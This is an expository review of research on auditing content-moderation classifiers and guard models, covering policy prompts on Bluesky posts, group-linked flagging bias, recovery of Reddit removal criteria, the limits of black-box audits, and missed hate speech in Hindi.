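An unwritten criterion can also exempt content that the policy bans. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found a case of this on the social network Bluesky. They collected 4,000 posts, judged each one themselves under Bluesky's policy, and compared two prompts for telling a model what to enforce. One contained the policy, which has 177 rules in about 3,000 words. The other contained posts that Bluesky had already moderated and ten safe posts.

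Even the longer prompt didn't contain the whole policy. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers filled in the details from Hive, whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels.

On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the rules and 0.59 with typical examples, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only about 27 of those posts were harmful, so the difference between rules and examples isn't meaningful. But models flagged roughly half as many posts with the detailed rules as with only a list of labels.

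Examples could introduce criteria that the written rules exclude. When given the rules, Gemma 4 passed 27 Bluesky-moderated posts that it flagged when given examples. The researchers' labels supported passing 22 of them, including "Performative horseshit", and the written rules allow crude language as exaggeration. The problem grew when the researchers chose examples for their similarity to the post under review. The models' average false-positive rate on random posts was 28.7% with these examples and 13.6% with typical ones, and the models wrongly labelled many more posts "rude" with the similar examples. Past decisions in a prompt are in effect a very small training set, and a model can pick up whatever words they happen to share.

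The researchers found the missed content when they tested Llama Guard 4 and Llama 4, the general-purpose model on which Meta based Llama Guard. They ran Llama Guard once with its own list of categories and once with Bluesky's policy.

| | Llama Guard 4, own list | Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | Llama 4, Bluesky's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts flagged | 11.5% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Safe posts from verified organisations flagged | 15.3% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
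| Harmful posts missed, among those Bluesky had labelled | 47% | 39% | 4% |
| Harmful posts missed, among similar ones Bluesky had not labelled | 53% | 48% | 7% |

Bluesky's policy made Llama Guard flag fewer safe posts, so the text in the prompt had some effect. (Chance and Chang list Llama Guard 3 among the systems that can't be steered, but they ran it only once and didn't try another policy.) Llama Guard still missed 39% of the harmful posts that Bluesky had labelled, while Llama 4 missed 4% with the same policy. Llama Guard often passed targeted insults and graphic content, although the policy defines both as violations.

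Because the posts and the policy were the same, the difference must come from how Meta turned one model into the other. Most likely, Llama Guard learned to detect the hazards on Meta's list and still does so when the prompt contains different rules. For Bluesky, this would amount to an unwritten exemption for rude posts, which an auditor who counted only false positives would miss.

Models sometimes disagree because a case is borderline and the policy permits either answer. One post said of a government, "Kill it with fire!" Gemma 4 passed it as political hyperbole, while Qwen 3.5 flagged it as a threat, and each cited a rule in support. When two of the researchers compared the models' decisions in such disagreements, they often couldn't agree on which was better (kappa = 0.27). Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether either model decided such cases differently for different groups.

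They found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 left 40% of the policy's rules uncited when judging the posts Bluesky had moderated. The models may have ignored those rules, or the rules may not have applied to any of the posts.

### Different lists, similar flags

When two guard models disagree, their written categories may be enough to explain why. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared three guard models with different category lists (Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard) on sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They also ran four filters that developers use to clean language models' training text: two word lists, one of sexual terms, and two trained classifiers.

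Many disagreements between the models followed differences in their written lists of categories. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, 69% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, 75% of MD-Judge's concerned representation and toxicity, and 23% of Qwen3Guard's concerned politically sensitive topics. If Qwen3Guard flags a sentence about a banned protest march and another model passes it, an auditor can find the reason by reading the two models' categories.

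The lists don't explain why all three models were more likely to flag sentences that mentioned certain groups. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged.

| | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 19.4 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 48.1 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 31.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3 | 43.6 | 56.5 | 42.1 | 98.7 |
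| Sexual word list | 76.8 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 47.3 | 99.3 |

The three models have different lists, and none has a category for mentioning a transgender person, so the pattern they share looks like a good candidate for an unwritten criterion. Stranisci and colleagues call this pattern the erasure of marginalised identities. But they calculated the rates only on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. In the last row, 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans contained a word from the sexual list. Many of these sentences may be pornographic spam, and sexual content is a written category for both Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

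Sentences about women and transgender people also contained listed words more often than those about men and cisgender people, so sexual content could explain part of those gaps too. The researchers could measure how much by comparing the groups separately among sentences with and without listed words, or by changing "transgender" to "cisgender" and running the models again. Without such a test, the audit shows that the models flag sentences about these groups more often in this collection, but not that mentioning the group is the reason.

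Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked the students whether they would remove each text rather than whether it fell under a category. The figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten flags broke the models' written rules. For example, all three guard models flagged an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, and one student worried that sex workers might feel unrepresented if it were removed. That is an objection to the rule, which the models may have applied correctly.

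### Can a prompt settle how a rule applies?

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that writing rules into a prompt can't guarantee how a model will apply them, partly because a platform's rules are only one layer of instructions and those from the model's developer take priority. The model may therefore follow a seemingly firm rule only as far as the developer's instructions allow. If those instructions are secret, they are unpublished rather than unwritten rules, since somebody wrote them. A platform can avoid them by running an open model on its own computers, but it still gets whatever the model learned in training.

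Neumann and colleagues also argue that moderators work out what a rule means by discussing difficult posts and hearing appeals. They fear that volunteers who hand this work to a model will lose their expertise, and that communities will start rewording their rules to suit the software. They want models only to assist human moderators, because a model can't be held accountable for a decision. They report no moderation experiment of their own, but Llama Guard's results on Bluesky's policy are what one would expect from their technical argument.

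Developers can train models to depend on the written policy. *CoPE* (2025) describes a method called contradictory example training, in which similar content receives opposite labels under different policies. For example, "Happy birthday to my favourite queer" breaks a policy that bans the word "queer" but complies with one that allows friendly uses, so a model that always flags the word will get one of the two labels wrong. The method is meant to prevent a model from succeeding by guesswork or "cultural intuition", so that it has to use the text of the policy.

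*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the actions of AI agents. Its 10,939 training examples include cases in which the same action complies with one policy and violates another. Other examples change the order of the rules or their identifiers, to teach the model that neither should affect the verdict.

This method answers the technical objection better than more careful wording could, because it penalises a model for following its habits instead of the policy. But it needs a correct answer for every example. *CoPE* requires each policy to dictate a clear classification, as far as "the inherent limitations of language" allow. Such training can teach a model to apply a rule that bans "queer" outright. It helps less with a rule that permits the word when the author's intention is clear, because the people who write the training examples may disagree about the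 intention.

Training a model to accept different policies has not always worked either. Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral, a guard model built for that purpose, with Bluesky's rules in its prompt. Fewer than 3% of the random posts were harmful, but Shieldstral flagged 34% of them. Mistral, the general-purpose model it is based on, flagged 10% under the same rules.

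## Recovering the enforced rule: methods and limits

Shieldstral clearly wasn't applying Bluesky's policy, but its errors don't show which rule it was applying instead. Most audits look for single features that change a decision. Stating a system's whole rule is harder because the statement has to predict decisions on untested posts.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, an early method that explains a single decision by querying the system about similar cases. In the paper's example, software refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job. LORE generates many slightly different applicants, records the software's answer for each, and fits a short set of rules to the answers. The result might be "refuse anyone aged 25 or under who has no job and wants more than 5,000". Anyone who applies this method to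 comments first has to decide what to vary, because a comment has no fields with known ranges, as a loan application does.

### Predicting removals on Reddit

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole sets of criteria from Reddit, a site made up of communities called subreddits. Each subreddit has official rules, such as "Be civil", that leave much to its moderators' judgment. Kim and colleagues combined comments that moderators had removed between May 2016 and March 2017 with an equal number that had stayed up. An earlier team had collected the removed comments by saving new comments and checking a day later which ones had disappeared. The data covered 97 subreddits, with 2,600 to 248,000 training comments for each.

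They trained a separate Partial Attention Transformer (PAT) model for each subreddit. During training, a program cuts a random phrase out of each comment. For example, it might split "You asked a stupid question" into "a stupid" and "You asked [gap] question". The model scores the two pieces separately, and the program adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. This teaches the model to score fragments, so the researchers could give it a phrase on its own and get an estimated probability of removal.

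Thousands of phrases, one to nine words long, received a score for each subreddit. "Russian" scored 0.96 in the politics subreddit, compared with an average of 0.56, because users there were accusing each other of being Russian spies. "Asian man" scored 0.96 in the video game subreddit r/Games but 0.49 in the politics subreddit.

The researchers tested how well the models predicted removals, using 100 comments from each subreddit. AUC in the table is the chance that a model scores a random removed comment higher than a random surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

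| Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, reading the full text | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| PAT, reading the text in two pieces | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| PAT, averaging three-word windows | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the official rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |

PAT was almost as accurate as BERT when it scored whole comments in two pieces. But the published criteria are mostly short phrases, so the three-word result better indicates how much they can predict. Its F1 of 0.69 is only slightly above the 0.67 that a program would score by flagging everything, if half of the test comments were removed ones, as in the training data. The AUC of 0.83 is better evidence that short phrases carry information about removals.

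ChatGPT did no better on average when it had the official rules. Kim and colleagues suggest that it already recognises common violations, such as incivility and spam, and that people often can't infer a subreddit's more specific criteria from its rules. The second explanation would support the idea of unwritten criteria, but the task also changed. Without the rules, ChatGPT had to predict whether moderators would delete a comment, and with them it had to judge whether the rules prohibited it. It could correctly answer that a comment broke no rule and still fail to predict its removal.

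The average also hides some improvements. The rules raised ChatGPT's F1 from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games and from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball. BERT, trained on past removals, still scored much higher, at 0.85 and 0.82.

The phrases suggest what BERT had learned. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" and "thinking about starting" predicted removal. The subreddit has a rule against separate threads about a user's own team, so moderators may have been enforcing it, but the data don't show which thread a comment came from. In r/Games, place names such as "Utah" predicted removal, which the researchers attribute to strict enforcement of a rule against off-topic comments. The names of some games and companies also predicted removal. When the researchers read the comments, they found that moderators had often removed criticism of games companies. This is their best candidate for an unwritten criterion,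 though they think the moderators may have felt that the comments added nothing to the discussion.

### Why a predictive phrase may not be a reason

The word "mod", short for "moderator", scored above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. To see whether the models would flag any mention of moderators, Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that used the word without criticising anyone. Sixteen of 60 models flagged all 50 comments. The researchers didn't report a comparison with chatbot-written comments that left out "mod", and they acknowledge that the comments' unnatural style could have caused the flags.

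They also checked real comments and found that in 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed over 90% of the comments that mentioned "mod". The researchers take this as evidence of low tolerance for any discussion of moderators. But they seem to have calculated the removal rates on their balanced data. Moderators remove only about 5% of comments on Reddit, and at that rate, 90% in the balanced data corresponds to about 32% on the site. Many comments that mentioned a mod may therefore have stayed up even in these subreddits.

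A simpler explanation is that people who mention moderators are often complaining about them, and the models learned to associate the word with removal because moderators removed those complaints. Other predictive phrases have even less to do with the moderators' reasons. "Because you" belongs to a group of phrases with an average score of 0.57. Nobody bans "because you", but people use it when they address someone directly, including when they insult them. Kim and colleagues warn that their models may have learned such coincidences rather than what the moderators intended.

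The study also describes moderators' past decisions, whereas a toxicity classifier has its own training data and may respond to different phrases. But if a subreddit used one of the 16 models to remove comments automatically, the word "mod" could become a criterion even if no moderator had ever objected to it. To study Perspective this way, a researcher would have to train PAT on Perspective's flags instead of Reddit's removals. The phrases would then describe an imitation of Perspective, and any errors in the imitation would carry over to them.

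### A thousand combinations and fifty tests

An auditor who can query the classifier directly doesn't need an imitation of it, but no realistic number of queries will narrow the possibilities to a single rule. Suppose only ten features of a text matter, such as a swear word, a slur or the name of a group, and each is either present or absent. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and a complete rule specifies whether the classifier flags each one.

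If the audit covers 50 of the 1,024 combinations, 974 remain untested. The classifier might flag or pass each of these, so 2⁹⁷⁴ different complete rules (a 294-digit number) agree with all 50 results. More analysis of the same results can't identify the correct one.

The problem arises even with two features. Suppose a classifier passes a harmless sentence with neither a swear word nor a group's name, another with only a swear word, and a third with only a group's name. It may pass all harmless sentences, or it may flag swearing whenever a group's name is present. To find out, the auditor has to test a harmless sentence with both, such as "My Muslim neighbours make fucking great soup". HateCheck's profanity tests did not rule out the second possibility.

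Testing all 1,024 combinations would identify the enforced rule only if no other feature mattered. If it also matters whether the comment is short or long, there are 2,048 combinations, and the auditor has tested only half of them.

If changing "tall" to "gay" pushes a sentence over the threshold, this counterfactual substitution still shows that the word affected that decision, whatever the complete rule is. But the auditor needs further assumptions to extend the result to untested sentences.

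### Assumptions that narrow the choice

The assumption that narrows the possibilities most is that a single feature determines whether a text is flagged. With ten features, only 22 rules are then possible. The classifier could flag texts that have a particular feature (ten rules), flag texts that lack it (ten rules), flag everything, or flag nothing. Five well-chosen tests are enough to find the right rule, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 32 possibilities.

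A more realistic assumption is that each feature adds a fixed number of points to the score, whatever else the text contains. An auditor who can see the exact scores then needs eleven tests, one on a text with none of the features and ten on texts with one feature each. But Perspective's 2017 scores contradict this assumption, because the effect of "gay" depended heavily on the rest of the sentence.

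Auditors can also assume smoothness, meaning that similar texts get similar scores, so that each test gives evidence about the texts around it. Guidotti and colleagues make a related assumption, that a system's rule may be arbitrarily complicated overall but is simple near any single case. Whether smoothness holds for text depends on how the auditor measures similarity. CLIP rated the AAE and misspelled versions of the skateboard prompt almost equally similar to the original, but NSFW-T scored them very differently. An auditor who used CLIP to estimate untested scores would have got one of them badly wrong.

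Finally, an auditor may prefer the simplest rule that fits. This is a sensible way to choose what to test next, but training doesn't favour rules that are short in English. "Slurs are hateful" is short and fits many of HateCheck's results, but the models treated some slurs very differently from others. The auditor can check a simple rule by using it to predict the results of new tests before running them.

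An auditor who knows how a model works can justify assumptions that would otherwise be guesses. Davidson and colleagues trained models that only counted words and short phrases, so an auditor could safely ignore any rule that depended on how distant parts of a tweet fit together. An auditor who can only submit texts and read the scores usually doesn't know how the model works.

### What 300 clean results allow

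An auditor can use random sampling to estimate how often a classifier makes mistakes without assuming anything about its rule. Suppose the auditor submits 300 harmless comments, chosen independently and at random, and the classifier flags none. If its false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. But on a site that receives 100,000 harmless comments a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 mistaken flags daily. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, the auditor would need to submit about 3,000 harmless comments and again see no flags.

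The false-positive rate can also be low overall but very high for a small group of comments. Suppose one harmless comment in a thousand contains a reclaimed slur and the classifier flags every such comment. A random sample of 300 harmless comments has a 74% chance of containing none of them, so the auditor would probably miss the problem. To check reclaimed slurs, the auditor has to sample comments that contain them.

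Sentences made from the same template aren't independent. If 300 sentences came from 20 templates and the classifier's decision depended only on the template, the auditor would have only 20 independent results. Even if none of the 20 were false positives, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 14%.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Queries can reveal failures but can't prove there are none. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the tests can correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a service runs a list of banned words alongside its classifier, the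 auditor may not be able to tell which one produced a flag.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system. Training data alone doesn't provide this evidence, since engineers can use the same data to build models that differ widely in accuracy and fairness. Black-box audits are also cheaper, expose fewer trade secrets, and don't need redesigning whenever the developer changes the model's internal structure.

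Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough, and Casper and colleagues accept that it is useful, so the two papers disagree less than their arguments suggest. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. For example, a New York City law requires bias audits of hiring software. Because the law concerns the rates at which the software selects different groups, Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than queries, provided the auditor knows what the applicants are like. Similarly, queries on representative posts can show that a classifier flags harmless AAE posts more often than others, but showing that no feature of the dialect ever affects a decision would take much more.

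Cen and Alur also point out that the result of an audit depends on what the auditor presumes. If the auditor presumes that a classifier follows its policy, the company has an incentive to disclose as little as possible, because a lack of evidence leaves the presumption in place. A clean result then means only that the auditor failed to find a violation. If the auditor presumes that the classifier doesn't follow its policy, the company has to provide evidence that it does.

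Calling the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice goes too far. The paper that makes this claim later lists, among the remaining concerns, how to ensure that the evidence from an audit reflects the deployed system.

An auditor with the model's weights, the numbers set in training, could run a fixed copy as often as necessary. The auditor could also calculate which small changes to a text would raise its score most, instead of guessing, and examine what information the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If a second program can't tell from the chatbot's internal representations whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot isn't adapting its answers than a set of harmless-looking answers would be.

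An auditor could likewise test whether a program can detect AAE from a classifier's internal numbers. If it can't, the classifier is unlikely to penalise the dialect as such, although a more powerful program might still detect it. If it can, the information is present but may not affect the score. The weights determine the score of every possible text, but nobody can read them as a rule. Researchers still have to test Detoxify to learn how it treats swearing, even though it is open source.

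Training data can show where a criterion came from. Dixon and colleagues could trace a bias by changing the data and retraining their model, but outside auditors couldn't run that experiment on Perspective.

The guidelines and internal lists would show whether anyone had written the criterion down, as Meta had with "tugeges". Testing is still necessary, because raters and reviewers don't always follow these documents.

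Companies may object that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights, or having them work on the premises, as international nuclear inspectors do.

### Perspective's unnumbered versions

Perspective had no public version numbers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw announced updates only in a group, and said the announcements there could not cover every change. The researchers accept that updates were necessary because slurs and coded language change, but say Jigsaw should have documented them.

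Without version numbers, a researcher who gets a different score from an earlier study may not know whether the earlier study contained a mistake or Jigsaw had changed the model. The later version that moved so many texts from toxic to non-toxic also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used test of toxicity in their writing. An auditor can check for such changes by submitting the same few hundred sentences at the beginning and end of a study. A changed score would reveal an update, though unchanged scores wouldn't rule one out.

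Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. An insult after that point would therefore not have affected the score. Somebody presumably programmed this limit, which would make it an unpublished rule rather than an unwritten criterion. Tests on short sentences like "I am a gay man" could not have found it.

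After Perspective closes, outsiders will no longer be able to query it. To preserve some evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. They gathered the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026, so the archive may contain scores from more than one version. They recorded the time of each query in place of a version number.

Researchers will still be able to compare error rates on the archived texts, which include some matched sentences that Dixon and colleagues made from templates. But they won't be able to change a word in an archived comment and get a new score. If an old study found a difference between two groups and nobody has checked whether swearing explains it, researchers will be limited to the comparisons the archive allows. Nobody can now check the 2017 scores, because the version that produced them is gone. Hartmann and colleagues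 have asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines, which would let researchers run new tests on any versions it released.

### When few false positives are a bad sign

A complete description of an enforced definition must also cover the harmful texts that the system lets through. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) showed how misleading an audit can be if it leaves those texts out. Sabadin is the founder and chief executive of Tuteliq, a Swedish company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior adviser.

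Five open systems were tested on HateCheck's English sentences and similar collections in ten other languages. The harmless sentences resembled hate, for example by quoting it to object to it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table compares English with Hindi. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless sentences flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful sentences missed.

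| System | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3 / 15.0 | 22.7 / 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2 / 8.6 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The keyword list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences because its Hindi words are in the Devanagari script, while the test used Latin letters, as many Hindi speakers do online. The three guard models also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, and missed more hateful ones. An auditor who counted only false positives would conclude that these four systems treated Hindi speakers best.

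For two of the systems, PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard, that ranking could be due to chance. PolyGuard flagged 56.7% of the harmless sentences in Hindi and 58.9% in Dutch, the next lowest. Neither system's false-positive rates varied more between languages than Sabadin and colleagues would expect if it treated every language equally. In their simulations, when a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and an auditor runs 100 tests in each, the best and worst results differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The differences in missed hate were much too large to be due to chance.

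The tie to Tuteliq matters more for the paper's wider argument than for its Hindi result. The paper argues that software should recognise harmful behaviour rather than harmful words, and Tuteliq is developing such software, though the study didn't test any of its products. The Hindi result doesn't depend on that argument, and other researchers can check it because the systems, sentences and analysis code are public. But developers designed the guard models to screen requests to chatbots, so the percentages may not show how well the models would moderate a website.

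The same problem can affect comparisons between dialects. OpenAI's moderation service missed more harmful image prompts in AAE than in standard English, but a study of false positives alone would have found almost no difference between the two.

Counting both kinds of error also shows whether changing the threshold could help. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, more than in any language except Hindi. Changing the threshold could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.
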